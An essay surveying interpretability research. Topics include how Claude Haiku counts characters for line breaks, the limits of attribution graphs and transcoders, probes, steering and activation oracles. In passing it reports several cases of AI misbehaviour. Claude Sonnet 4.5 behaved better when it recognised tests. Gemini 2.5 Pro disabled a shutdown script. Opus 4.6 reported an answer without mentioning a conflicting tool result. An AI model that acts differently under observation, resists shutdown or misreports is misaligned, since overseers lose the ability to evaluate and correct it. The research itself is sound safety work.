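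The attribution graph contained features for the current position in the line, the line's width, the number of characters remaining and the planned next word. These features were enough to outline an algorithm, in which the model subtracts the current position from the width and checks whether the next word fits, but not to explain how the model subtracts.

Attention heads in the first two layers compute the count. Each head makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects it for unusually long or short tokens. The summed outputs of five first-layer heads accounted for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across both layers accounted for 97%.

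To see how Haiku stores the count, the researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The curve is a one-dimensional *manifold*, which means that one number, the count, is enough to locate a point on it. Placing 150 clearly separated values on a straight line would need some very long vectors, and giving each count its own dimension would need 150 dimensions. A curve that twists through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without such long vectors or so many dimensions.

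Haiku also uses the curve. The researchers could change whether Haiku broke the line by replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for another count, even when they changed only the six dimensions. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

Haiku then compares the count with the width, which it stores at the previous line break. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, form a query from the count and a key from the width. A single circle shows how the comparison works. Suppose a count $i$ lies at the angle $\omega i$ and a width $w$ lies at $\omega w$. If the head's weights rotate the count by a further $\omega\varepsilon$, the match between query and key is

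$$\cos\big(\omega\,(w - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The count and the width match best when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. If they were values on a straight line, a boundary head could only multiply them, and the result would keep growing as the line got longer. In Haiku's residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's weights transform them, the best-matching pairs have a similarity close to 1.

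Haiku combines several heads that rotate the count by different amounts, because a single head is not precise enough. One head's output, for example, is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain.

For the final decision about whether to break the line, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. Adding these representations keeps the two values separate, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple classifier from this boundary. It scored a position where the line should break higher than one where it shouldn't in 91% of comparisons.

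Gurnee and colleagues used their account to find inputs that make the model fail. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a changed passage in a common format for recording edits to code. When the researchers put "@@" into the passage about aluminum, these heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the line break correctly. Of the 180 two-character strings they then tried, only a few badly disrupted the prediction, and most of those were related to code. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. Finding these inputs required knowing what the heads were for, but not the shape of the curve.

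### What many separate features cost

Ten features cover Haiku's curve, and each is active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Usually two are active at once, and their strengths give the position on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues therefore regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. A boundary head's effect can likewise be described as one rotation or as a long list of connections between count features and width features. Someone with only the list could see each connection but would not know that one rotation produces them all.

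Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax". They think the feature description may well be true, and that any true, understandable description is an achievement. But they think people who stop there understand the computation in a needlessly complicated way. The geometry also helped them predict what else they would find. After finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted that there would be others, since one head could not produce enough curvature in the output.

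But the researchers probably wouldn't have found the curve without the features. They had first tried probes and patching, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For instance, they didn't know to separate the line width from the current count, or that Haiku stores the width only at line breaks. The geometric description also took a lot of their time, and it worked best for quantities they could name and vary. For the choice of the next word, they relied on features alone.

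### Line breaking in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on five families of open models, using 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted the right line break 12% to 20% of the time, while Gemma 2 models did so 71% to 78% of the time. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached 64%, while the largest GPT-2 reached 20%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more than size.

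The stronger models had curves similar to Haiku's, with two differences. In Haiku, a linear probe could read the count almost perfectly after an early layer. In the seven open models that T-Tech probed, the best layer for reading the count ranged from 3 to 18. Three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variation in all of these models except GPT-2, whereas Haiku needed six to capture 95%. This second difference may be partly due to the setup, because T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

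T-Tech didn't intervene on the models, so its results show where the count is readable but not whether the models use it. A model with a more readable count doesn't necessarily predict line breaks better. The probe explained 74% of the variation in position in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 49% in Gemma-3-4B, but the Pythia model predicted only 36% of line breaks correctly, while every Gemma 3 model tested predicted at least 64%.

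### Labels that missed the role

T-Tech also examined sparse autoencoder features for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. In Llama, one feature is most active about 62 characters after a line break, and the peaks of the 20 features that varied most with position covered almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, the selected features reproduced most of the curve, so the autoencoders had found the relevant parts. But the automatic descriptions of the features often sounded plausible while leaving out their role in tracking position.

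People make similar mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could not tell the features apart by reading examples, only by measuring them on text they had wrapped at known widths. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", because in their examples a 5 usually came next. Testing 7 + 8 would distinguish the two labels, because the sum also ends in 5 but should not activate the lookup feature.

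With addition, researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums and correct a mistaken label. They can't list every request that a model might refuse, so a mistaken label for a refusal feature would be much harder to notice. Ameisen and colleagues raise this worry.

Sometimes no single feature matches the label a researcher wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. When they group such features by hand, they add an abstraction that is missing from the dictionary of features.

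### Matching the output by storing cases

An attribution graph describes a transcoder's features, so it is accurate only to the extent that the transcoder works as the network does. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing a layer's output with few active features, so the transcoder may compute that output in different steps from the layer.

A small example shows how a transcoder can replace a rule with stored cases. Suppose a layer receives two numbers and outputs their absolute values, and the training data contains only the inputs (3, −4) and (−4, 3). A transcoder that followed the rule would have separate features for the size of each number. On (3, −4), these would have strengths of 3 and 4. But it could instead use one feature for each training case:

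$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6x_1 - 0.8x_2), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2)$$

Let $z_1$ add 0.6 and 0.8 to the two outputs for each unit of strength, and let $z_2$ add 0.8 and 0.6. For the input (3, −4), $z_1$ is 5 and $z_2$ is 0, so the output is (3, 4), which is correct. The output for (−4, 3) is also correct. The total feature strength is 5 instead of 7, so a penalty on feature strength favours the stored cases over the rule.

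If the input changes to (3, 4), the layer still outputs (3, 4), but both features are zero and the transcoder outputs (0, 0). Tests on the training inputs would not have revealed this difference. An attribution graph for (3, −4) would show one feature for that pair of numbers and would not show that the layer processes the two numbers separately.

Real transcoders learn from far more varied data, which makes storing every case harder, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the network's. To look for such differences, they made the same changes to the network and its substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The match also seemed to get slightly worse with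 larger dictionaries, as we would expect if the extra features stored more cases.

This matters for the addition graph because a feature for "6 plus 9" looks much like a stored case. The evidence that Haiku itself uses such a step comes from outside the transcoder. The interventions changed the real model's answers, and Nikankin and colleagues found comparable patterns in the neurons of other models.

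### How many prompts the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues, who did the work on Haiku, write that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. The transcoder substitute for an 18-layer model matched the model on about half of the prompts, but that figure measures agreement between the two models rather than insight, and it covers only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

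The estimate of a quarter is a judgement about how often researchers learned something interesting, not about how much of what Haiku does the graphs explain. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The method sometimes fails completely. In one test, Haiku had to choose which of three years the Second World War ended in. The graph showed a feature for the text that follows option B, and this feature led to the answer "B". The graph didn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened through attention, which the method holds fixed. In another test, Haiku refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was unexplained error, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

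Lindsey and colleagues therefore caution against relying on the method for safety audits. They write that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

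## Whether large networks have a short algorithm to find

When an attribution graph explains little about a prompt, the method may be inadequate, or the model may have no short algorithm to find. In the second case, people who say that interpretability needs an algorithm are asking for something that doesn't exist.

### The argument from incompressibility

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People who work with such code understand it well enough to teach it, vary it and reuse it on new problems. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

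They attribute this difference to where the information comes from. The training code is short because it leaves out everything the network will learn from data. Much of that can't be derived from general rules, so a system that knows it has to store it. For example, adults know that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones.

Lillicrap and Kording use two games to show that some tasks take far fewer rules to describe than others. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position at a glance. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out many others that would still improve a player's game, which is why instructional books on Go have had limited success.

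Hendrycks and Hiscott make a related argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A faithful account of a model has to cover rare cases, because they often carry the risks. Rare cases follow no simple rule, so the account has to be detailed, but people can only grasp a short one. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think a paragraph is unlikely to capture the model's behaviour. If it could, engineers could probably replace the model with a far smaller one.

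### No algorithm, no short algorithm and no single algorithm

Every network has an algorithm in the trivial sense that Davies and Khakzar set aside, but every accurate description of a large network's steps may be about as long as its weights.

A counting argument shows that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so we can't assume that a network's weights have one. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ strings that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one $n$-bit string in 1,000 can have a description that saves more than ten bits. Trained weights aren't random strings, so they may well be exceptions, but we need a reason to think so.

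It is also hard to show that a particular network has no short description. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for proofs that people cannot understand a network trained on a complex task. But no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, so repeated failure to find a short algorithm does not prove that none exists.

A network might also have several short algorithms and use different ones for different inputs, as the heuristics account of addition suggests. This is less of an obstacle to understanding if researchers can say which algorithm applies where, as Li and colleagues did for one algorithm in Gemma. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is about length, so it applies to a collection of algorithms only if the collection is very long.

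### Why code can describe more than a list

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives a reason to hope that we can read a network's weights as we read code. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody could understand a language model by listing its response to each one. Programmers face the same problem with software and solve it by reading the code. A few lines of code can add any two numbers of up to 100 digits, although a table of the answers would need $10^{200}$ entries. Olah calls code a "non-exponential description" of a program's behaviour. The weights of a network are also a finite description, and a network that handles new prompts correctly can't be looking them up in a list.

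This argument shows that the description can be far shorter than a list of cases, but it could still be too long to read. A trillion weights are far fewer than $10^{94}$ prompts, but still far more than anyone could read. Olah accepts this and warns that we should expect interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

The comparison with software weakens the claim that people can only grasp a short account. An operating system is much too long for anyone to hold in mind, but engineers can understand it one part at a time because its memory divides into variables with stable meanings. As Olah points out, a reader learns nothing from "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y stand for. On this view, a long account of a network would be acceptable if each part were short and made sense on its own. Whether large networks divide up this way is a separate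 question from how far they compress.

### From compressing a network to reading it

A common reply to the incompressibility argument is that a network can't generalise without compressing what it has learned. Grokking, in which a network switches from memorising to generalising, offers some support. Beckmann and Queloz write that a network's internal complexity usually falls during this switch, on measures such as minimum description length.

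There is also a standard result in learning theory. Suppose a rule has a description of $L$ bits in a code fixed in advance, and it makes no mistakes on $n$ random examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

$$\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is about 0.7%. A short rule that fits a lot of data will therefore generalise.

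But the result doesn't show that everything that generalises is short. A program can classify a new picture by copying the label of the most similar picture in its training set. This can work well with enough examples, but the program has to store all of them, so it is long even though its procedure is short. Large language models may be partly like this, with a compact way of retrieving facts from an enormous store. Researchers could then explain the retrieval without listing the facts. Their explanation would leave out too much to replace the model, but it could still be true and useful.

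Even when a network can be compressed, the result may be unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, don't readily compress below about 100,000 parameters, and that people can't understand the compressed versions either. This is to be expected because any pattern left in a file can be used to compress it further. A perfectly compressed file therefore looks random, without the repetition and descriptive names found in readable code.

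A readable description of a network may even need more parts than the network itself. If superposition is the right account, an ordinary network approximates a much larger one in which each part has a single meaning and few connections. How much a network can be compressed is therefore poor evidence for or against people being able to understand it.

In Go, too, a short description of the function doesn't explain the steps a network takes. A page of code can specify perfect play by searching every continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best move. The code is readable and defines the function a strong player is trying to approximate, but it would never finish running, and no Go-playing network works this way.

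### Describing what a network must compute

That suggests a middle position, in which we describe what a network has to compute but make no claim about its steps. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this position in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Their argument is mainly about the human mind, but they apply it to artificial networks too. Symbolic systems, such as grammar, logic and computer code, combine discrete symbols by rules. Griffiths and colleagues think these systems are useful for describing the problem a network solves, at Marr's computational level, but that the network may solve it without using anything like symbols and rules.

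For example, in one study, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data had. English grammar is a good description of the constraints the model learned to satisfy, but the result doesn't show that GPT-2 applies rules of grammar. Similarly, Bayes' rule can describe either the ideal answer to a problem or the steps somebody follows to reach it.

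This is still an abstract computational description, so the middle position requires abstraction even though it no longer demands an algorithm. Its weakness is that it mostly describes cases where the network succeeds. Griffiths and colleagues note that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request. A grammar won't explain why, but they expect accounts of the underlying processes to capture such behaviour.

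### The beliefs of an ideal observer

Researchers can also use computational-level descriptions to predict what they will find inside a network. The best examples come from *hidden Markov models*, which are simple machines that produce sequences of tokens. At each step, the machine emits a token and moves to a new hidden state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens and must infer the state from them.

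*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that repeatedly outputs a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1), in that order. Before seeing any output, an observer gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, because the random digit is 1 only half the time. The observer then gives a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second token is also 1, it must be the random digit, so the next token will be 0.

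In general, if $\eta$ is the row of probabilities that the observer gives to the states, then after token $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving from each state to each other state. Dividing the new entries by their sum makes them add up to 1 and gives the observer's *belief state*. With three hidden states, the belief state is a point in a triangle. For some machines, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

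Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from one of these machines, then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The map's output showed the predicted fractal, and in one check it did so on the 80% of the data they had left out of the fit. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

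The network could in principle have kept only what it needed to predict the next token. In the first example, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next after both "01" and "10". But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence began with "01", and is 0 only a quarter of the time if it began with "10". An ideal observer therefore has to distinguish the two cases. To test whether transformers do, Shai and colleagues used a machine that emits two random bits and then their XOR. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while those between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The researchers found the beliefs only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

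These predictions came from the task alone. Shai and colleagues made no claim about how the network updates its beliefs. Attention takes in all the earlier tokens at once, so the network doesn't apply Bayes' rule one token at a time, as one might expect. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied what small transformers do instead in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. The attention head starts from the belief an observer would have before seeing any tokens and adds a separate correction for each token. The correction shrinks with distance, in one network by a factor of 0.55 per step back. The resulting beliefs form a different fractal from the correct one, and the MLP then turns them into a close match for the ideal beliefs. The computational description was right and helped the researchers find the algorithm, but they couldn't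 have deduced the algorithm from it.

### Beliefs in large language models

Large models show similar geometry for sequences that they first receive in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, a linear map accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs. When the researchers replaced the model's belief with another in the later layers, its predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief. Inserting an unrelated belief didn't have this effect.

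The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Balcells and colleagues chose machines that the models predicted well, and for most kinds of machine the linear map also scored surprisingly high on much simpler sequences. The interventions may have worked by changing only the part of the belief that determines the next token. The researchers also stress that accurate predictions don't show how a model makes them, because a rule of thumb about the last few tokens could be just as accurate.

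In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind LLMs' predictions by comparing 12 LLMs with known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models. As the prompts grew longer, the LLMs' predictions generally approached the best possible ones, but no single class of method matched them in every setting. Of the three classes that remained plausible, two predict from a window of recent tokens, and the third builds estimates from how often short runs of tokens occur.

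This is the strongest argument for describing a large model by what it computes, because "predicts nearly optimally" fits the models across many settings and no single known algorithm does. The models may still use a single algorithm that Dai and colleagues didn't test, and the three classes are related, since all can work from the same kind of features of past tokens.

The approach is much harder to apply to ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden states that generate it. Shai and colleagues expect that beliefs about language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress them. One way to compress them is to represent parts of the world separately. For example, ten independent machines with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but an observer who tracks each machine separately needs only 30 probabilities. *Transformers learn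 factored representations* (2026) argues that this saving puts extreme pressure on the largest models to split up what they learn. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports separate representations of this kind in transformers trained on data from interacting agents. If large models do the same, researchers could describe their beliefs one part at a time, as Olah hoped.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

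Researchers can train a network that is more likely to have short algorithms, instead of searching for them in an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

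They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

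The circuit for closing a string has only 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also caused errors, as expected if the circuit averages over all the preceding tokens. Nobody would have found these errors from the description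 "closes brackets correctly". Ordinary models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues say that the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. A more modest hope is to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, and look for the same patterns in larger models.

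Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Later work has looked more closely at the small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. But Drori, who replicated Gao and colleagues' main results in the 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match what the full model does. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing the rest of a network at its average activations is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

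Finding small circuits in a specially trained model does not show that ordinary models have them. To test for a connection, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues instead trace circuits directly through the MLP neurons of ordinary language models. They report that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

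Closing a string is a simple task, more like playing tic-tac-toe than Go, so success on such tasks is weak evidence about the behaviour that Lillicrap and Kording thought incompressible. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Even if simple descriptions exist, the circuits would be so large that researchers might need other AI systems to understand them.

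## Methods that do without an algorithmic description

A large network may have no short algorithm to find, so it matters how much researchers can achieve without one. Several existing methods don't describe the steps of the computation, and supporters think these methods can achieve some of interpretability's aims. Critics reply that people still bring abstract ideas to these methods when they choose a label, a question or a test.

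### Probes and steering vectors

Suppose a researcher wants to detect harmful requests. She runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

To classify a new request with activation vector $h$, she computes $h \cdot w$ and treats a high score as a warning. A linear probe computes the same kind of score, but a training procedure picks the direction $w$ that best separates the examples. To steer the model, she adds a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes:

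$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model the other way. The researcher doesn't need to know how the model computes the property or what later layers do with it.

However, the direction depends entirely on the examples. For instance, activations might have two coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for whether the request ends in a bracket. If the harmful examples average (2, 0) and the harmless ones (0, 2), then $w$ is (2, −2). A harmful request that ends in a bracket, at (2, 2), scores 0, and so does a harmless request without one, at (0, 0). The method therefore doesn't distinguish these two requests, even though it separates the original examples perfectly.

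Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem in 2025, when they compared probes with sparse autoencoders. Their two sets of requests differed in formatting, including brackets at the end, and they had to remove the differences. Autoencoder features helped them notice the problem, although Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could detect similar problems.

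Smith and colleagues then trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on others with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model only to put a harmful text into capitals. A linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

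This is a good result for monitoring, but we learn little about the model from it. The labels describe the request, whether or not the model refuses it, so the probe doesn't predict what the model will do. Smith and colleagues also concede that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent and that the probe may combine many other concepts.

### Steering compared with sparse autoencoders

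In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting and steering hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. For each concept, they used 72 responses that included it and 72 ordinary ones. A language model gave each steered response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a fluent response about the bridge that ignored the instruction scored zero.

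Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further). Methods such as the difference of averages were best at detecting the concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

The test set may have disadvantaged the autoencoders. Its concepts came from the labels of autoencoder features, so a feature with a poor label would fail even if it did something useful. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and label features, and their autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. The rebuttal is only partial, because an autoencoder's main attraction is that it can find things nobody has named, and this procedure starts from named concepts.

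### The case for pragmatic interpretability

In light of such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete account of a network, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

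Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

The example is strong evidence that control doesn't require an account of the model's algorithm, but it provides much less assurance about how the model would behave if it thought nobody was testing it. The steering only partly solved the problem and could have changed other things about the model, so the actual rate of misbehavior in that situation may not be 8%.

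To expect the subtraction to work, the researchers also needed a hypothesis about the model's steps. They had to suppose that the model recognises a test and behaves better as a result, which is a rough, common-sense algorithm. The pragmatists can reply that their result doesn't depend on the hypothesis being right in detail, because they measured the change in behaviour directly. Smith and colleagues similarly wanted a task that one could describe "without making any reference to interpretability".

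In another of the team's examples, the researchers explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation is abstract because it describes the model as weighing two instructions, but it doesn't describe how the network does so.

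*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that when researchers compare every method with baselines that ignore a model's internals, they end up keeping whatever work improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others, who don't know the goal, try to find it. The team also thinks some researchers should keep pursuing more ambitious work.

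The team is less hopeful about assurance. Its leader, Neel Nanda, sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. If Nanda is right, the ambitious approach won't provide that assurance either.

### Asking questions about activations

Researchers have to train a separate probe for each question. In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed training a language model to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations, a task called LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of questions.

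An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, software adds an activation $v$ from the other model to the oracle's own vector $h$ at each placeholder, after scaling $v$ to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions that the other model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. In about 600,000, according to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (2026), the oracle had to give words just before or after a passage. Researchers can get all the right answers from the text or its existing labels without knowing how the model works.

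Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that held hidden information. In one test, they used 20 models trained to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For secret instructions that the model received in code, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way, and the hidden words didn't appear in the prompts, so the results are evidence that oracles can extract information from activations. But the oracle failed to name the hidden word about four times in five, so an auditor would still need a way to check its answers.

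A 2026 ICML paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports less success. When a logic puzzle lacked key information, an oracle couldn't identify what had confused the model. It was better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but its correct answers seemed mostly to repeat nearby keywords. On topics censored in Chinese models, its answers came mostly from its own earlier training. A useful check is to ask the same question without an activation. If the answer doesn't change, the activation probably contributed nothing.

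The abstraction can also come from the question. Asking "Is the model aware that it is being tested?" assumes a category that might not match anything in the network, and the oracle can give a plausible answer even if nothing matches. In a later study of similar oracles, simple rewording changed scores by about 10%.

### Describing activations without a question

That study, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also tried to remove the question. Anthropic's researchers trained two language models together. A verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both for reducing the error. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the share of variation that survives is

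$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

This share reached 0.6 to 0.8. The system is an autoencoder like the sparse kind, but with English text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct description. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation. The verbaliser's output also contains many false claims about the text the model has just processed, and further training didn't make them less common. Its broad themes are more reliable than its details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

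The texts can still help researchers find the cause of a behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's texts repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They could correct such data without knowing what algorithm made the model switch.

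Researchers can also check a text by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the text to mouse words. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in texts about a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number the user had asked for. The second result is better evidence because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it couldn't simply have promoted a word in the answer.

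These texts are abstract descriptions of what a model represents at one moment, not of the steps it takes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the method can't currently give insight into "the algorithms a model implements". But readers may infer an algorithm by combining several texts. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later retrieved that stored answer. Storing and retrieving a value are algorithmic steps. The researchers inferred them from texts at different tokens, then supported the inference with an attribution graph.

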